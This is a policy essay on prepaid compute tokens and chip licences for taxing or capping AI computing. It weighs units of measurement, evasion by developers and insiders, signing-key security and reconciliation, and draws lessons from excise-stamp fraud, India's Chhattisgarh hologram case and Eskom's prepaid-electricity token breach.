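Some distillers thought the stamp had been pointless from the start. Alan Powell, who founded the British Distillers Alliance, said there had been no significant spirits fraud for almost ten years before the law passed. Hohwieler reported in *‘Controversial’ alcohol duty stamp scheme axed* that Powell accused officials of miscalculating the losses by £600 million a year and then pressing on "to combat a fraud that did not exist". Powell was campaigning for the companies that bore the cost, but the government did lower its estimate of spirits fraud before the scheme began, which gives his complaint some support.

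The British decision is good evidence against issuing free tokens just to mark computing that developers already report. It is much weaker evidence about prepaid tokens, because the British stamp never collected duty. HMRC did not give forgery as a reason for ending the stamp. The negligible revenue effect was a forecast, so it doesn't show whether evasion rose afterwards.

### Fixing the price or the number

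A government that issues tokens can set a levy or a cap. With a levy, it fixes the price and sells as many tokens as developers want, which makes the charge predictable but not the amount of computing. With a cap, it fixes the number of tokens and lets the price move.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a cap modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and limit the total computing available for them. Developers would need permits, measured in units of computing, and could trade them. An independent evaluation would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. The chips would not have to check anything, so these permits are closer to an account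 than to a chip licence.

A run that needs 500,000 permits at the standard rate would need 400,000 with a multiplier of 0.8 and 750,000 with a multiplier of 1.5. A developer that persuaded its evaluator to lower the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would need 350,000 fewer permits without forging any. The regulator would therefore have to guard the evaluations as carefully as the permits.

Christoph admits that computing is not the same as harm, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. He also recalls that Europe's regulators issued too many carbon permits at first, and the price crashed. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%. Choosing the right number of tokens could be harder for computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a cap based on an old forecast might be far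 off.

He also warns that developers could split their work to stay under the threshold. If permits were compulsory only above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> could stop at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, save the model and begin a "new" run from the saved copy. Six such runs would finish the training without a permit. The regulator could respond by counting all the compute used to train the finished model, as the EU's AI Act does for its own threshold.

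Charging from the first operation would also work, since there would be no threshold to stay under, but everyone with an AI chip would then need tokens. According to Epoch AI, the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so many universities, banks and smaller companies would need them too.

A government could give capped tokens away. Bornstein and Bedi explain that many leading carbon markets hand out allowances free, partly to discourage companies from moving abroad. One method, grandfathering, gives each company allowances for a fixed fraction of its past use. If the fraction were 0.9, a developer whose computing had quadrupled since the baseline year would get tokens for only 22.5% of its current needs. Developers would also have a reason to overstate their computing in the baseline year, whereas the usual temptation is to understate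 it.

Benchmarking instead multiplies a company's output by a standard allowance per unit. For AI, that might be the number of requests answered times a standard number of FLOP per request. Benchmarking rewards efficiency, but it would not limit total computing if the number of requests kept growing.

Free tokens under a cap would still be worth forging. Unlike Britain's free stamps, they would be scarce, and a developer that ran out might pay a great deal for more.

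### Counting FLOP

The choice of unit matters because each unit can be cheated in a different way. FLOP is the obvious choice for training, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to measure it. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they achieved. The auditor can also calculate FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every text token, two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards and correct it.

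Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion text tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the short formula is only about 6% too low.

The two methods don't always agree so well. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A run that needed 500,000 tokens by one method could need 700,000 by the other, and a developer would presumably declare the lower figure.

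A developer could also easily misstate the inputs. Chips usually achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak speed in training, so the same chips running for the same number of weeks could plausibly do three times as much work in one case as in another. Chips also typically do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that used the 8-bit format and declared the 16-bit one would report half the true total.

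The largest gap is probably in what counts as training. There is no agreed standard, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Most estimates cover only the main part of the final run, while the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments, but Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research used most of OpenAI's development computing in 2024. What is counted can also change which of two models ranks higher. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that its whole development probably used more.

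A developer could therefore cut its bill by calling part of a training run an experiment. A chip licence would prevent this if every operation counted against the chip's allowance, whatever its purpose, but the developer would then pay for its experiments as well.

### Counting chip-hours

Cloud companies already meter and bill by the chip-hour, which makes it the easiest unit to audit. But an hour on a new chip buys more computing than an hour on an old one. In late 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack beat every earlier system on six of seven training benchmarks with the same number of chips as its predecessor (Rojas, 2026, *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*). A flat charge per chip-hour would therefore favour whoever could afford the newest hardware.

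The tax office could weight each hour by the speed of the chip. A dishonest developer might then misdescribe its chips, leave a rack off the list or claim that working chips had been idle. False claims of idleness would be hard to spot in a large cluster, because with 100,000 chips something fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that regulators accept totals rather than a log for every chip. That is practical, but it would also make it easier for a developer to report a few thousand working chips as broken.

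### Counting requests and text tokens

Access tokens could pay for requests, which a model provider's server can easily count. But requests vary widely in size. Bornstein and Bedi put the average request at 750 text tokens, including the answer, or about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP for a model with half a trillion parameters. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request that used 2,624 text tokens just for reasoning hidden from the customer.

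If every request cost the same, customers would pack many questions into one request. Providers could cheat too, because an AI agent may call a model many times to answer one request. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that providers could bill customers for more of these hidden calls than the job required. To evade a levy, a provider would instead declare the request but not the calls that followed it.

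Text tokens are a finer measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing them at the point of sale, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar's worth. They prefer text tokens to FLOP partly because engineers keep making models more efficient. If a model came to need half as many FLOP to write the same web page, a FLOP tax on that page would halve, even though the page replaced just as much human work.

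The weakness is that providers count the text tokens themselves. The same sentence can break into different numbers of text tokens depending on the model and the language, and sometimes in several valid ways within one model. A provider could report the shortest version, omit hidden reasoning or misstate which model it had used. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company hosting the model check the count. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. They concede that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps. Companies that run open models on their own chips would avoid the cloud company's check.

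Providers gain by overstating text token counts to customers and understating them to the tax office. According to *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an outside auditor can use about 70 queries to reliably catch a provider that misreports its counts. But a provider could give every customer an honest count and still send the tax office a false total, so inspectors would also have to add up the customers' bills.

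FLOP is the better unit for a chip licence because a chip cannot measure how much a piece of text is worth. But FLOP fits training better than inference, which also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Text tokens are probably the least bad unit for access tokens.

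### A training run of 500,000 tokens

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose a developer repeats that run with chip licences that each cover 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, ten times as much as the compute tokens in the opening example. The run would need 500,000 licences, or five per chip if the developer has 100,000 chips.

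An H100 has a peak speed of nearly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. At about 40% of that, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, it uses up one token in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The whole run takes about 145 days, which is rather slow compared with the usual range of two to four months given by Erben and colleagues.

One token covers 694 chip-hours, which cost $1,389 at $2 an hour. A 1% levy adds about $14 to each token and $7 million to the whole run, on top of nearly $700 million for the chip-hours.

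Rents have changed since $2 an hour was typical. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median hourly rents for November 2026 of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and $5.45 for the newest group. The last row of the table assumes that a newer chip delivers 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP a second.

| Chip and hourly rent | Time to use one token | Length of run with 100,000 chips | 1% levy per token | 1% levy on the run |
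|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 | 29 days | 145 days | $14 | $6.9 million |
| H100 at $1.60 | 29 days | 145 days | $11 | $5.6 million |
| Newer chip at $5.45 | 12 days | 58 days | $15 | $7.6 million |

The levy hardly changes, because the newer chip costs more but finishes sooner. It depends more on the price a developer pays for the same chip. In September 2026, some specialist companies offered H100s from $1.99 an hour, while the big cloud companies charged $6.88 to $14.24, according to IntuitionLabs. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent. A fixed charge per token would avoid arguments over which price to use.

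The scope of the token matters far more than any of this. If OpenAI had kept its entire end-of-2025 capacity busy for a year at the same efficiency, it would have used about 22 million tokens. At $14 per token, the levy would have been just over $300 million, compared with $7 million for the single run.

These numbers will also soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a run one year later might need 2.5 million tokens. Clusters of more than 100,000 chips are already outgrowing single data centres, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes efforts to link sites in different regions. A developer could then use tokens under several tax authorities during one run.

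### What a false token is worth

With a 1% levy, a developer that forged every token in this example would save $7 million on a $700 million project, which is a poor reason to risk prosecution. A cigarette smuggler has proportionally much more to gain. If auditors caught the developer a year later, the government could still collect the unpaid levy.

A cap can make a false token worth far more than the levy. If the government refuses to issue tokens for the run, and the developer expects the finished model to earn $1 billion more than it costs, the 500,000 false tokens are worth up to $1 billion to the developer. That is up to $2,000 each, or more than 140 times the levy.

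If the developer could legally buy tokens from a competitor, a counterfeit would be worth only the market price of a real token. But that price would depend on how much other developers expected to earn from their own runs, so it could also be far above $14. To a developer that the government had barred from buying tokens, a counterfeit would be worth as much as the forbidden run.

A token secure enough for a levy may therefore be much too weak for a cap. Nobody would spend $50 million to steal the issuer's secret key or defeat the meters on 100,000 chips in order to save $7 million on a levy, but somebody might if evading a cap were worth $1 billion. Making the developer pay afterward would not repair the damage, because the developer would already have the model.

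### The off-switch objection

Anyone who can withhold tokens can stop the chips that need them. Nvidia, whose chips do much of the world's AI computing, objects to such power in principle. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. In it, he called such built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

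Reber mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use Nvidia's chips. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found flaws that let outsiders tamper with it, and users distrusted it because the government had access.

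Nvidia also has sales to protect. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Customers abroad might well avoid a chip that needed regular permission from an American issuer.

Supporters of tokens can reply that much of Reber's case concerns secret controls, which act without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas a token scheme could be public, with its rules in the contract of sale. But Reber also objects to any control permanently built into the hardware, secret or not. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, but a licence check that the user could turn off would not limit anyone.

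Another reply is that withholding a token does not have to stop a chip immediately. In the example above, an H100 with a fresh token could keep working for 29 days after the issuer closed, and one with all five tokens could finish the run. A hospital could keep a year's supply. An attack on the issuer would then be much less dangerous than an attack on a remote switch. But these reserves would also let a developer continue for weeks after the government decided to stop it. Smaller tokens would shorten that delay but make an outage at the issuer more harmful.

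The government could also exempt chips in medical and safety equipment, or let a chip without a token run slowly instead of shutting down. Exemptions would give developers a reason to disguise training chips as exempt ones. Letting chips run slowly would protect a scanner only if it could still work at the lower speed.

None of these replies removes the objection to a cap, because the power to refuse computing is the reason for having a cap. A levy does not need that power. With an account, a company that disputes its tax bill could keep using its chips while a court decides.

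## Issuing and selling tokens without losing control of supply

A government that chose tokens over tax accounts would have to make, sell and keep count of the tokens. Digital signatures would stop outsiders from forging them, because nobody can sign a token without the secret key, but would not stop the people who run the signing machine from making extra ones. If an official signed 1,000 extra tokens, chips would accept them all, because their signatures would be as valid as those on tokens that somebody had paid for.

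The official would be misissuing tokens rather than forging them, so a stronger signature would not help. Researchers in New York could identify forged cigarette stamps under a microscope because the forgers had got the lettering wrong, but the official's tokens would contain no such errors.

Under a cap, bribes could be large. A developer that expected to gain $1 billion from a forbidden run of 500,000 tokens could offer 1% of that gain, or $10 million, to anyone able to sign the tokens. A criminal case in India and a breach at South Africa's electricity company suggest how an issuer could lose control.

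### Duplicate holograms in Chhattisgarh

Investigators allege that between 2019 and 2022 officials and businessmen in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh ran a second liquor trade through the state's shops. Legal bottles carried a security hologram, which worked much like an excise stamp, and passed through state warehouses before reaching the shops.

The alleged fraud began with the contract for the holograms. The state's anti-corruption bureau believes that three senior officials changed the eligibility conditions so that Prizm Holography, based in Noida, near Delhi, could win the tender despite lacking basic technical qualifications. The accused allegedly took eight paise (0.08 rupees) per label, according to The Hitavada's *Rtd IAS officer Niranjan Das held* (2025).

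Prizm then allegedly supplied duplicate holograms. Distillers made extra liquor, two men provided extra bottles, and another moved the goods with forged permits. Contractors who provided shop workers helped sell the bottles without recording the sales. These allegations come from the bureau's charge sheet of October 2026, as described in The Hitavada's *LIQUOR SCAM, Rs 1,000 cr party fund trail surfaces* (2026). The duplicates allowed thousands of cases to bypass the state warehouses, according to NDTV's *'Bigg Boss' Of Chhattisgarh Liquor Scam* (2025).

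The bureau values this part of the trade at Rs 2,174.67 crore (21.7 billion rupees, or roughly $250 million) and counts 6,050,950 cases, or about Rs 3,594 a case. If a case held 48 small bottles, each hologram was used to sell about Rs 75 of liquor, more than 900 times the alleged commission on the label. Excise officials allegedly received Rs 140 a case, about 4% of the liquor's value, to allow the sales, according to ThePrint's *Political figures, bureaucrats formed syndicate to perpetrate Chhattisgarh liquor ‘scam’* (2025).

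If the allegations are true, the state would not have noticed the extra bottles by comparing official records, because people at every stage, from printing the holograms to selling the bottles, were taking part. The records of holograms printed would have agreed with those of bottles filled, and the warehouse's recorded deliveries with the shops' recorded sales.

News reports call the holograms "fake", "counterfeit" and "duplicate", sometimes in the same article. If the official supplier made them, they were misissued, but a seizure record would probably have listed them as forgeries or omitted them.

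The courts have not yet settled any of this. The Enforcement Directorate, the federal agency that investigates money laundering, filed what it called its final charge sheet on 26 December 2025. The document had more than 29,800 pages and named over 80 people and companies, including Prizm, according to The Hitavada's *ED names 80+ accused in final liquor scam chargesheet* (2025). The agency still filed a supplementary complaint in October 2026, and the state bureau filed its tenth supplementary charge sheet five days later.

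The defence calls the case political. Chaitanya Baghel, a son of the former chief minister, is among the accused. His lawyer told NDTV that his client's arrest was based solely on the statement of a liquor trader who had since gone missing.

Courts have granted bail to several of the accused. In July 2026 the Allahabad High Court granted it to Niranjan Das, the former excise commissioner, in a linked case in Uttar Pradesh (LiveLaw, *Allahabad High Court Grants Bail To Former Chhattisgarh Excise Commissioner*, 2026). In November the Chhattisgarh High Court granted bail to Ramgopal Agrawal, a former party treasurer whom prosecutors accuse of directing cash deliveries. His lawyers questioned the reliability of the statements against him, and the court expected a long trial because of the number of witnesses (The Hitavada, *RS 3200 cr CHHATTisgarh liquor scam High Court grants bail*, 2026). Bail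 does not decide guilt, and there appears to have been no verdict by December 2026.

### Prepaid electricity tokens

Millions of South African households buy electricity in advance. A customer pays at a shop or by phone, receives a 20-digit number and types it into the meter, which adds the credit. These prepaid, single-use numbers are probably the closest widely used equivalent of a compute token.

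The Standard Transfer Specification, an international standard, defines what a token contains. According to the STS Association's *Token Types*, one kind of token adds credit in steps of a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, and another changes the secret key inside the meter. The vending system encrypts each credit token for a particular meter, so another meter will reject it.

A twenty-digit token is too short to hold the kind of digital signature a chip licence would carry, so the vending system and the meter share a secret instead. A thief who extracted the secret from one meter could make tokens only for that meter. But the vending system must be able to make tokens for every customer, so anyone who controls it can produce as much credit as they like.

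The meter also has to reject a token that the customer has already used. Each token contains an identifier, which is the number of minutes from the start of 1993 to when the vending system made the token. For a token made at noon on 1 January 2024, the identifier is 16,304,400. The meter stores the identifiers of recent tokens, so it rejects the token if the customer types the same 20 digits again. It also rejects tokens that are too old to check against its list.

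The identifier has 24 bits, so it can count up to 16,777,215. It reached that limit on 24 November 2024, almost 32 years after it started, and went back to zero. Without an update, every meter would have treated a new token as one from 1993 and rejected it.

Resetting the meter's memory would have fixed that, but it would also have erased the meter's record of used tokens, so customers could have reused tokens from old receipts. The STS Association therefore required each meter to get a new secret key along with the reset, so that tokens made under the old key would no longer work. Every meter needed its own key-change tokens.

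Eskom, the state-owned company that supplies most of South Africa's electricity, recoded 7.2 million meters. Eskom's *Annual Financial Statements 2025* (2025) says the project helped uncover about 2.2 million "zero buyers", customers who had a prepaid meter but bought no electricity. By March 2025 Eskom had cut that number by almost 900,000.

A compute-token issuer could avoid this deadline by using a longer number. It would still need a way to change keys on every chip at short notice in case of a theft.

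### The breach at Eskom

Eskom disclosed in December 2024 that someone had used its online vending system to make illicit tokens in bulk. The investigation was one reason Eskom published its annual results late, according to the Mail & Guardian. Eskom's chairman, Mteto Nyati, said the company suspected its staff of colluding with outsiders who had breached the system's controls.

TechCentral reported that Eskom could not say how many illicit tokens existed or how much electricity each was worth. According to Eskom's accounts, a meter accepts an illicit token and adds the credit as usual. Eskom then has to supply electricity it has not been paid for, possibly months later if the customer saves the token.

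The R23 billion loss (roughly $1.3 billion) often mentioned in news reports is Eskom's estimate for all electricity theft in the year to March 2024, including illegal connections and tampered meters. Nobody knows what share came from tokens. The estimate is based on the price Eskom would have charged for the electricity. Eskom's accounts put the same year's loss at R6.4 billion because they count only the cost of generating the power.

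Eskom cannot tell how much electricity it loses to illicit tokens because of how it calculates the loss. It starts with the electricity it produced, subtracts what it sold and an estimate of what the wires and transformers wasted, and attributes the rest to theft and similar causes. That remainder includes both electricity obtained with illicit tokens and electricity taken by running a wire around the meter.

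In July 2025 Eskom said the breach had revealed weaknesses in physical and computer security. It had suspended the employees implicated so far and brought in an outside IT company, according to SAnews' *Eskom strengthens system against fraudulent tokens generation* (2025). By September it had dismissed some of those employees. Eskom (2025) announced that fraud linked to the vending system was down to "very low levels of activity".

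Less than two weeks later, the company wrote in its accounts that its possible further losses from illicit tokens "cannot be reliably measured", because it was unsure how many tokens existed and how many of them customers had already used. Both statements could be true if Eskom had stopped most new fraud but did not know how many old tokens customers still had. The key change must have cancelled some of those, but according to the accounts, others might still work.

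The two documents are harder to reconcile on municipalities, many of which sell electricity themselves. The September statement said that municipal vending systems were separate and that Eskom's tokens would not work in municipal meters. The accounts said the breach had produced illicit tokens for municipalities that used Eskom's platform.

In January 2026 Eskom reported no new breaches but was still working to replace the vending system (SAnews, *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system*, 2026). In its next annual report, published at the end of August, Eskom repeated that it could not measure the exposure. Mawson (2026), in *Eskom's R30bn profit can't outrun R6bn electricity theft*, put the cost of theft and other non-technical losses at R6.6 billion, down from R7.1 billion a year earlier. McLeod (2026), in *The R45-billion missing from Eskom's income statement*, valued the latest loss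 at R29 billion, based on the price to customers. Neither figure shows how much of the loss involved tokens.

Eskom's record is stronger evidence about compute tokens than the Indian case, because Eskom admits the breach and the tokens were digital. It also shows that an issuer can make single-use tokens that work properly in the meter and still lose control of supply. Eskom does not say in any of its published accounts of the breach that anyone broke the encryption.

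A dishonest employee could stockpile electricity tokens to sell to any buyer, but could not do the same with chip licences, because a chip would accept only a licence issued in response to its latest request. Once the issuer regained control of its signing machine, any further loss would be limited to the computing that already licensed chips could still do. But if the employee had copied the secret key, they could continue to issue licences without the machine.

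### Protecting the signing key

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that someone who stole the key for chip licences could make an unlimited number of valid licences and bypass the scheme entirely. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, keeping the keys in secure hardware and using separate keys for different batches of chips.

The toy signature from the opening section shows how two parties can share a key. The secret key was 7, and the signature on the message 4 was 16. Suppose the tax office holds 3 and a court holds 4, which add up to 7. The tax office raises the message to the third power and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The court raises it to the fourth power and gets 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature as before.

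The chip checks the combined signature as it would any other. Neither office can sign alone, and neither has to reveal its share of the signing key to the other. An issuer would probably want any three of five parties to be able to sign, so that one office could not stop the country's AI chips by losing power or refusing to sign.

If each of five signers had a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer. Assuming independence is optimistic, and five signers who all answered to the same minister would be little safer than one. In Chhattisgarh, the alleged conspirators included the excise commissioner, the head of the state liquor company, the hologram supplier and the distillers.

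The signers should therefore have different interests. One could be the tax office, another a court, and a third a body chosen by rival developers, who would not want a competitor to get free tokens. Under an international agreement, some signers could be other governments, as Petrie mentions. Rivals might also refuse lawful requests out of self-interest, which is another reason not to require all five signatures.

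People could not inspect every request, however. Petrie's design puts many security circuits on each chip, and each circuit needs its own licence. With a million chips, a thousand circuits on each and two licences a day per circuit, the signers would have to approve 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers would have to approve the requests, and they would need a record of who had paid.

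If all five computers relied on the same sales ledger, one false entry would produce a valid licence with every signature it needed, and the corrupt official would not have to bribe any signers. To prevent this, each signer would have to confirm the payment separately, perhaps by getting its own copy of the bank's records.

A hardware security module helps protect the signing key from theft. It is a tamper-resistant computer that signs tokens without releasing the key. If the issuer also creates the key inside the module, no employee ever has a copy. An employee who can send commands to the module can still get tokens signed, but a module that counted its signatures and stopped at a daily limit would limit how many they could get each day.

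Jacqui Muller, a researcher at a South African college, lists hardware-secured token generation among the standard controls in Eskom's response. She thinks the technology is less challenging than phasing out old systems, according to Belgium Campus iTversity's *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach*. A compute-token issuer would start without old systems but would accumulate many over 20 years.

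Using a separate key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If every batch had fewer than 10,000 chips, one stolen key would not allow use on that scale. A million chips would then need more than 100 keys. Keeping all the keys in one building, under the same staff, would remove most of this protection.

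Batches matter even more because Petrie's main design builds the public key permanently into the chip's circuits. This stops anyone from replacing it with a key of their own, but also stops the issuer from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen. Eskom could change the keys in 7.2 million meters by sending out numbers, but an issuer of chip licences might have to either replace the affected chips or tolerate unlimited licences for them. It could reduce that risk by building in public keys for several signers and requiring signatures from at least three, so that one stolen key would be useless on its own.

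The issuer could also lose the keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently when their licences ran out. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Dividing a key among five parties, any three of whom can sign, helps against both loss and theft, because the issuer can still sign after losing two shares and a thief would need to steal three.

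An issuer would also have to choose who supplies the signing hardware. A developer that could influence that choice might not need to bribe anyone afterwards. If each signer used a module from a different manufacturer, a dishonest supplier would control only one signature.

### Matching payments, tokens and use

To find out whether these protections had worked, the issuer would have to compare the tokens that customers paid for with those it issued and those that chips used, preferably every day.

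Suppose developers start the day with 12,000 unused tokens. They pay for another 4,000, the issuer records 4,000 in its ledger and the chips report using 3,700. The developers should have 12,300 left (12,000 + 4,000 − 3,700). The table shows the same day's figures under four kinds of fraud, each involving 200 tokens.

| What happens | Paid for | In the ledger | Reported used | Reported unused | Result |
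|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,700 | 12,300 | Everything matches |
| A clerk gives tokens away and records them | 4,000 | 4,200 | 3,700 | 12,500 | Caught: 200 more issued than paid for |
| An insider signs tokens without recording them, and the chips report using them | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 12,300 | Caught: only 12,100 should be left |
| The same, but the developer also hides 200 unused tokens | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 12,100 | Totals match; serial numbers expose the fraud |
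| An insider signs tokens without recording them, and the chips do not report using them | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,700 | 12,300 | Missed |

In the fourth case, the issuer needs serial numbers as well as totals. If every token has a serial number, the issuer can compare each used number with its ledger and find 200 that it never recorded. The insider could instead copy the serial numbers of lawful tokens, but each copied number would appear twice once the lawful token was used. The developer could avoid these duplicates by never using the lawful tokens, but it would have paid for them, so the false tokens would have saved it no money.

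The last fraud is the closest to Eskom's experience. Ordinary prepaid meters do not report to Eskom, so it could not compare the tokens customers had used with those it had sold. It is now installing smart meters, whose data can reveal the use of illicit tokens, and reconciling its figures every month. Mawson reported that installations fell 24% short of the target of 800,000 in the latest financial year, partly because installers faced violence and intimidation. Chips in a sealed data centre would have the same weakness as the old meters if their operator controlled every report that left the building.

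A counter inside the signing hardware would help detect the last fraud. It would show 4,200 signatures against 4,000 ledger entries, even if no chip reported anything. To get around it, the insider would have to tamper with the module or use a stolen copy of the key on another machine. The reconciliation would find nothing if the insider used a stolen key and the chips reported nothing.

The issuer would need to match amounts of computing as well as numbers of tokens. An insider could sign one token for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and record it as the usual 10<sup>21</sup>, giving a developer a thousand tokens' worth of computing without changing the count. The payment figure should come from the bank. If a clerk entered 200 imaginary sales at $14 each, the ledger would show $58,800 and the bank $56,000.

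Daily matching would work better for payments than for use. In the earlier example, an H100 took 29 days to use up a token, so an unrecorded token might not appear as used for a month. Chips could report partly used tokens every day, or the issuer could make each token smaller. Either change would produce more reports to check and more honest mistakes. If a chip broke with half a token unused, someone would have to decide whether the developer was telling the truth.

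An unusual pattern would not prove fraud either. In October 2026 City Power, Johannesburg's electricity company, was seeking a system to monitor prepaid purchases almost as they happened. *City Power's electricity theft crackdown faces data problem* (Mawson, 2026) reports experts' warnings that software could flag suspicious customers but could not distinguish theft from a legitimate change in buying without an audit. A household that stops buying tokens may have bypassed its meter or moved out. City Power had already audited 40,000 customers who had switched to prepaid meters but were not buying tokens. A developer that stopped buying compute tokens might have found another source or finished its training run, and the issuer would have to send someone to check.

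## Tying a token to a chip and destroying it in a training run

An issuer can count every token it signs and still lose revenue if a developer uses one twice. Excise stamps have the same weakness. If a stamp is still intact after a pack is opened, anyone who can move it to another pack can avoid the full tax on that second pack. The issuer would not see the loss in its records, because it printed and sold the stamp properly.

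### Washed stamps and used bands

During the American Civil War, the US government introduced stamp taxes on documents, photographs and packaged medicines. Whoever used a stamp had to cancel it by writing their initials and the date on it. Some people washed off the writing and reused the stamp. The Bureau of Internal Revenue received many reports of this after the first stamps came out, according to Siegel Auction Galleries.

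The bureau responded with stamps that washing would ruin. In 1871 it ordered a second issue on patented "chameleon" paper, whose red and blue silk fibres reacted to acids or alkalis, according to the stamp dealer Mystic Stamp Company. The bureau also expected new colours to help, because the dyes bled permanently in the washing solution, according to Jefcoat (2024), in *American Civil War Revenue Stamps on Photographs*.

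Postage stamps were also vulnerable to reuse. In July 1862, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to punish the fraudulent Sale or Use of Postage Stamps*, which made it a crime to remove the cancelling marks from a stamp in order to use it again. The act also banned knowingly buying or selling "washed or restored" stamps, so legislators evidently expected a trade in them.

A stamp was probably reused on a labour contract from January 1866, in which "John a freed man" agreed to work on a Georgia farm for a year for $130 and a suit of clothes. The contract has a one-cent stamp of the kind meant for packaged goods. *U.S. Civil War Era Fiscal History Panorama*, an exhibit of such documents, concludes that someone probably took it off a medicine package. A few surviving examples and many complaints are not enough to establish how common reuse was.

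In Bangladesh, manufacturers still reuse tax bands. Makers of biris, cheap hand-made cigarettes, must glue a paper band called a banderole to each packet. They prepay the tax by buying the bands at the post office, as with New York's stamps. BNTTP (2022) lists fake and reused bands among the major ways of evading tobacco tax there.

Whether a band can be reused depends partly on the packet. A tax official quoted in *Perspectives on reforming the tobacco tax administration system in Bangladesh* (Huque, Kashfi and colleagues, 2024) said that a smoker has to tear one kind of mark to open the packet, but with the other kind "you can just slide the packet". The banderole goes on the sliding packets, so it can stay intact when the packet is opened. Another official said that a biri band cost seven or eight paisa (0.07 to 0.08 taka) and that the tax on a packet was more than nine taka, which makes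 a used band worth over 100 times what it cost to print.

Huque and colleagues found that many small, unregistered manufacturers reused bands. This finding is informed opinion rather than a measurement, because it comes from documents, a workshop and interviews with 20 people, 14 of whom were current or former tax officials. One official had six officers to watch more than 150 biri factories.

Larger factories may also reuse bands. By law every cigarette packet needs a new band, but investigators who raided a factory in Chattogram found what they believed were used ones. They seized 600,000 cigarettes and put the evaded tax at 1.73 million taka, according to The Business Standard's *VAT raid in cigarette factory in Ctg*. If each packet held 20 cigarettes, that is about 58 taka of evaded tax per band.

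Surveys of cigarette packs would probably miss reused stamps. *Magnitude, structure and associated factors of illicit cigarette sales in Bangladesh* (Abdullah, Huque and colleagues, 2025) reports invalid tax stamps on 4.89% of 24,363 empty packs. The researchers judged a stamp invalid if it lacked the proper watermark or did not glow under ultraviolet light, and a genuine stamp reused on a second pack would pass both tests.

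Anyone reusing paper stamps has to collect them one at a time and remove them intact. A compute token is a file that a developer can copy instantly, and it has no paper to tear or ink to smear. Designers have proposed three substitutes for tearing. The chip can erase something when it uses a token, record which tokens it has used, or require a token that nobody could have made earlier.

### Coins that a chip burns and keys that it erases

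*Crypto-fed Computation*, the forum post that proposed feeding digital coins to chips, sketches several ways to do this. Its author suggested that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, might help pay for the work, and asked experts for better schemes.

In the coin version, a group of chips has its own digital wallet. The chips must destroy coins before they can compute, and the hardware fixes the ratio of coins to operations. An outside body keeps the chips running by adding coins to the wallet, and they stop when it is empty. Anyone could track the coins on a public ledger, so the body that monitors computing would not have to be the one that supplies the coins.

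The weak point, as the post acknowledges, is how the chip would verify that the coins had left the wallet. The chip's owner controls the cables, and an owner who could intercept the payment and send back a convincing false confirmation could use the chip and keep the coins. The author hoped that a good solution existed but did not have one.

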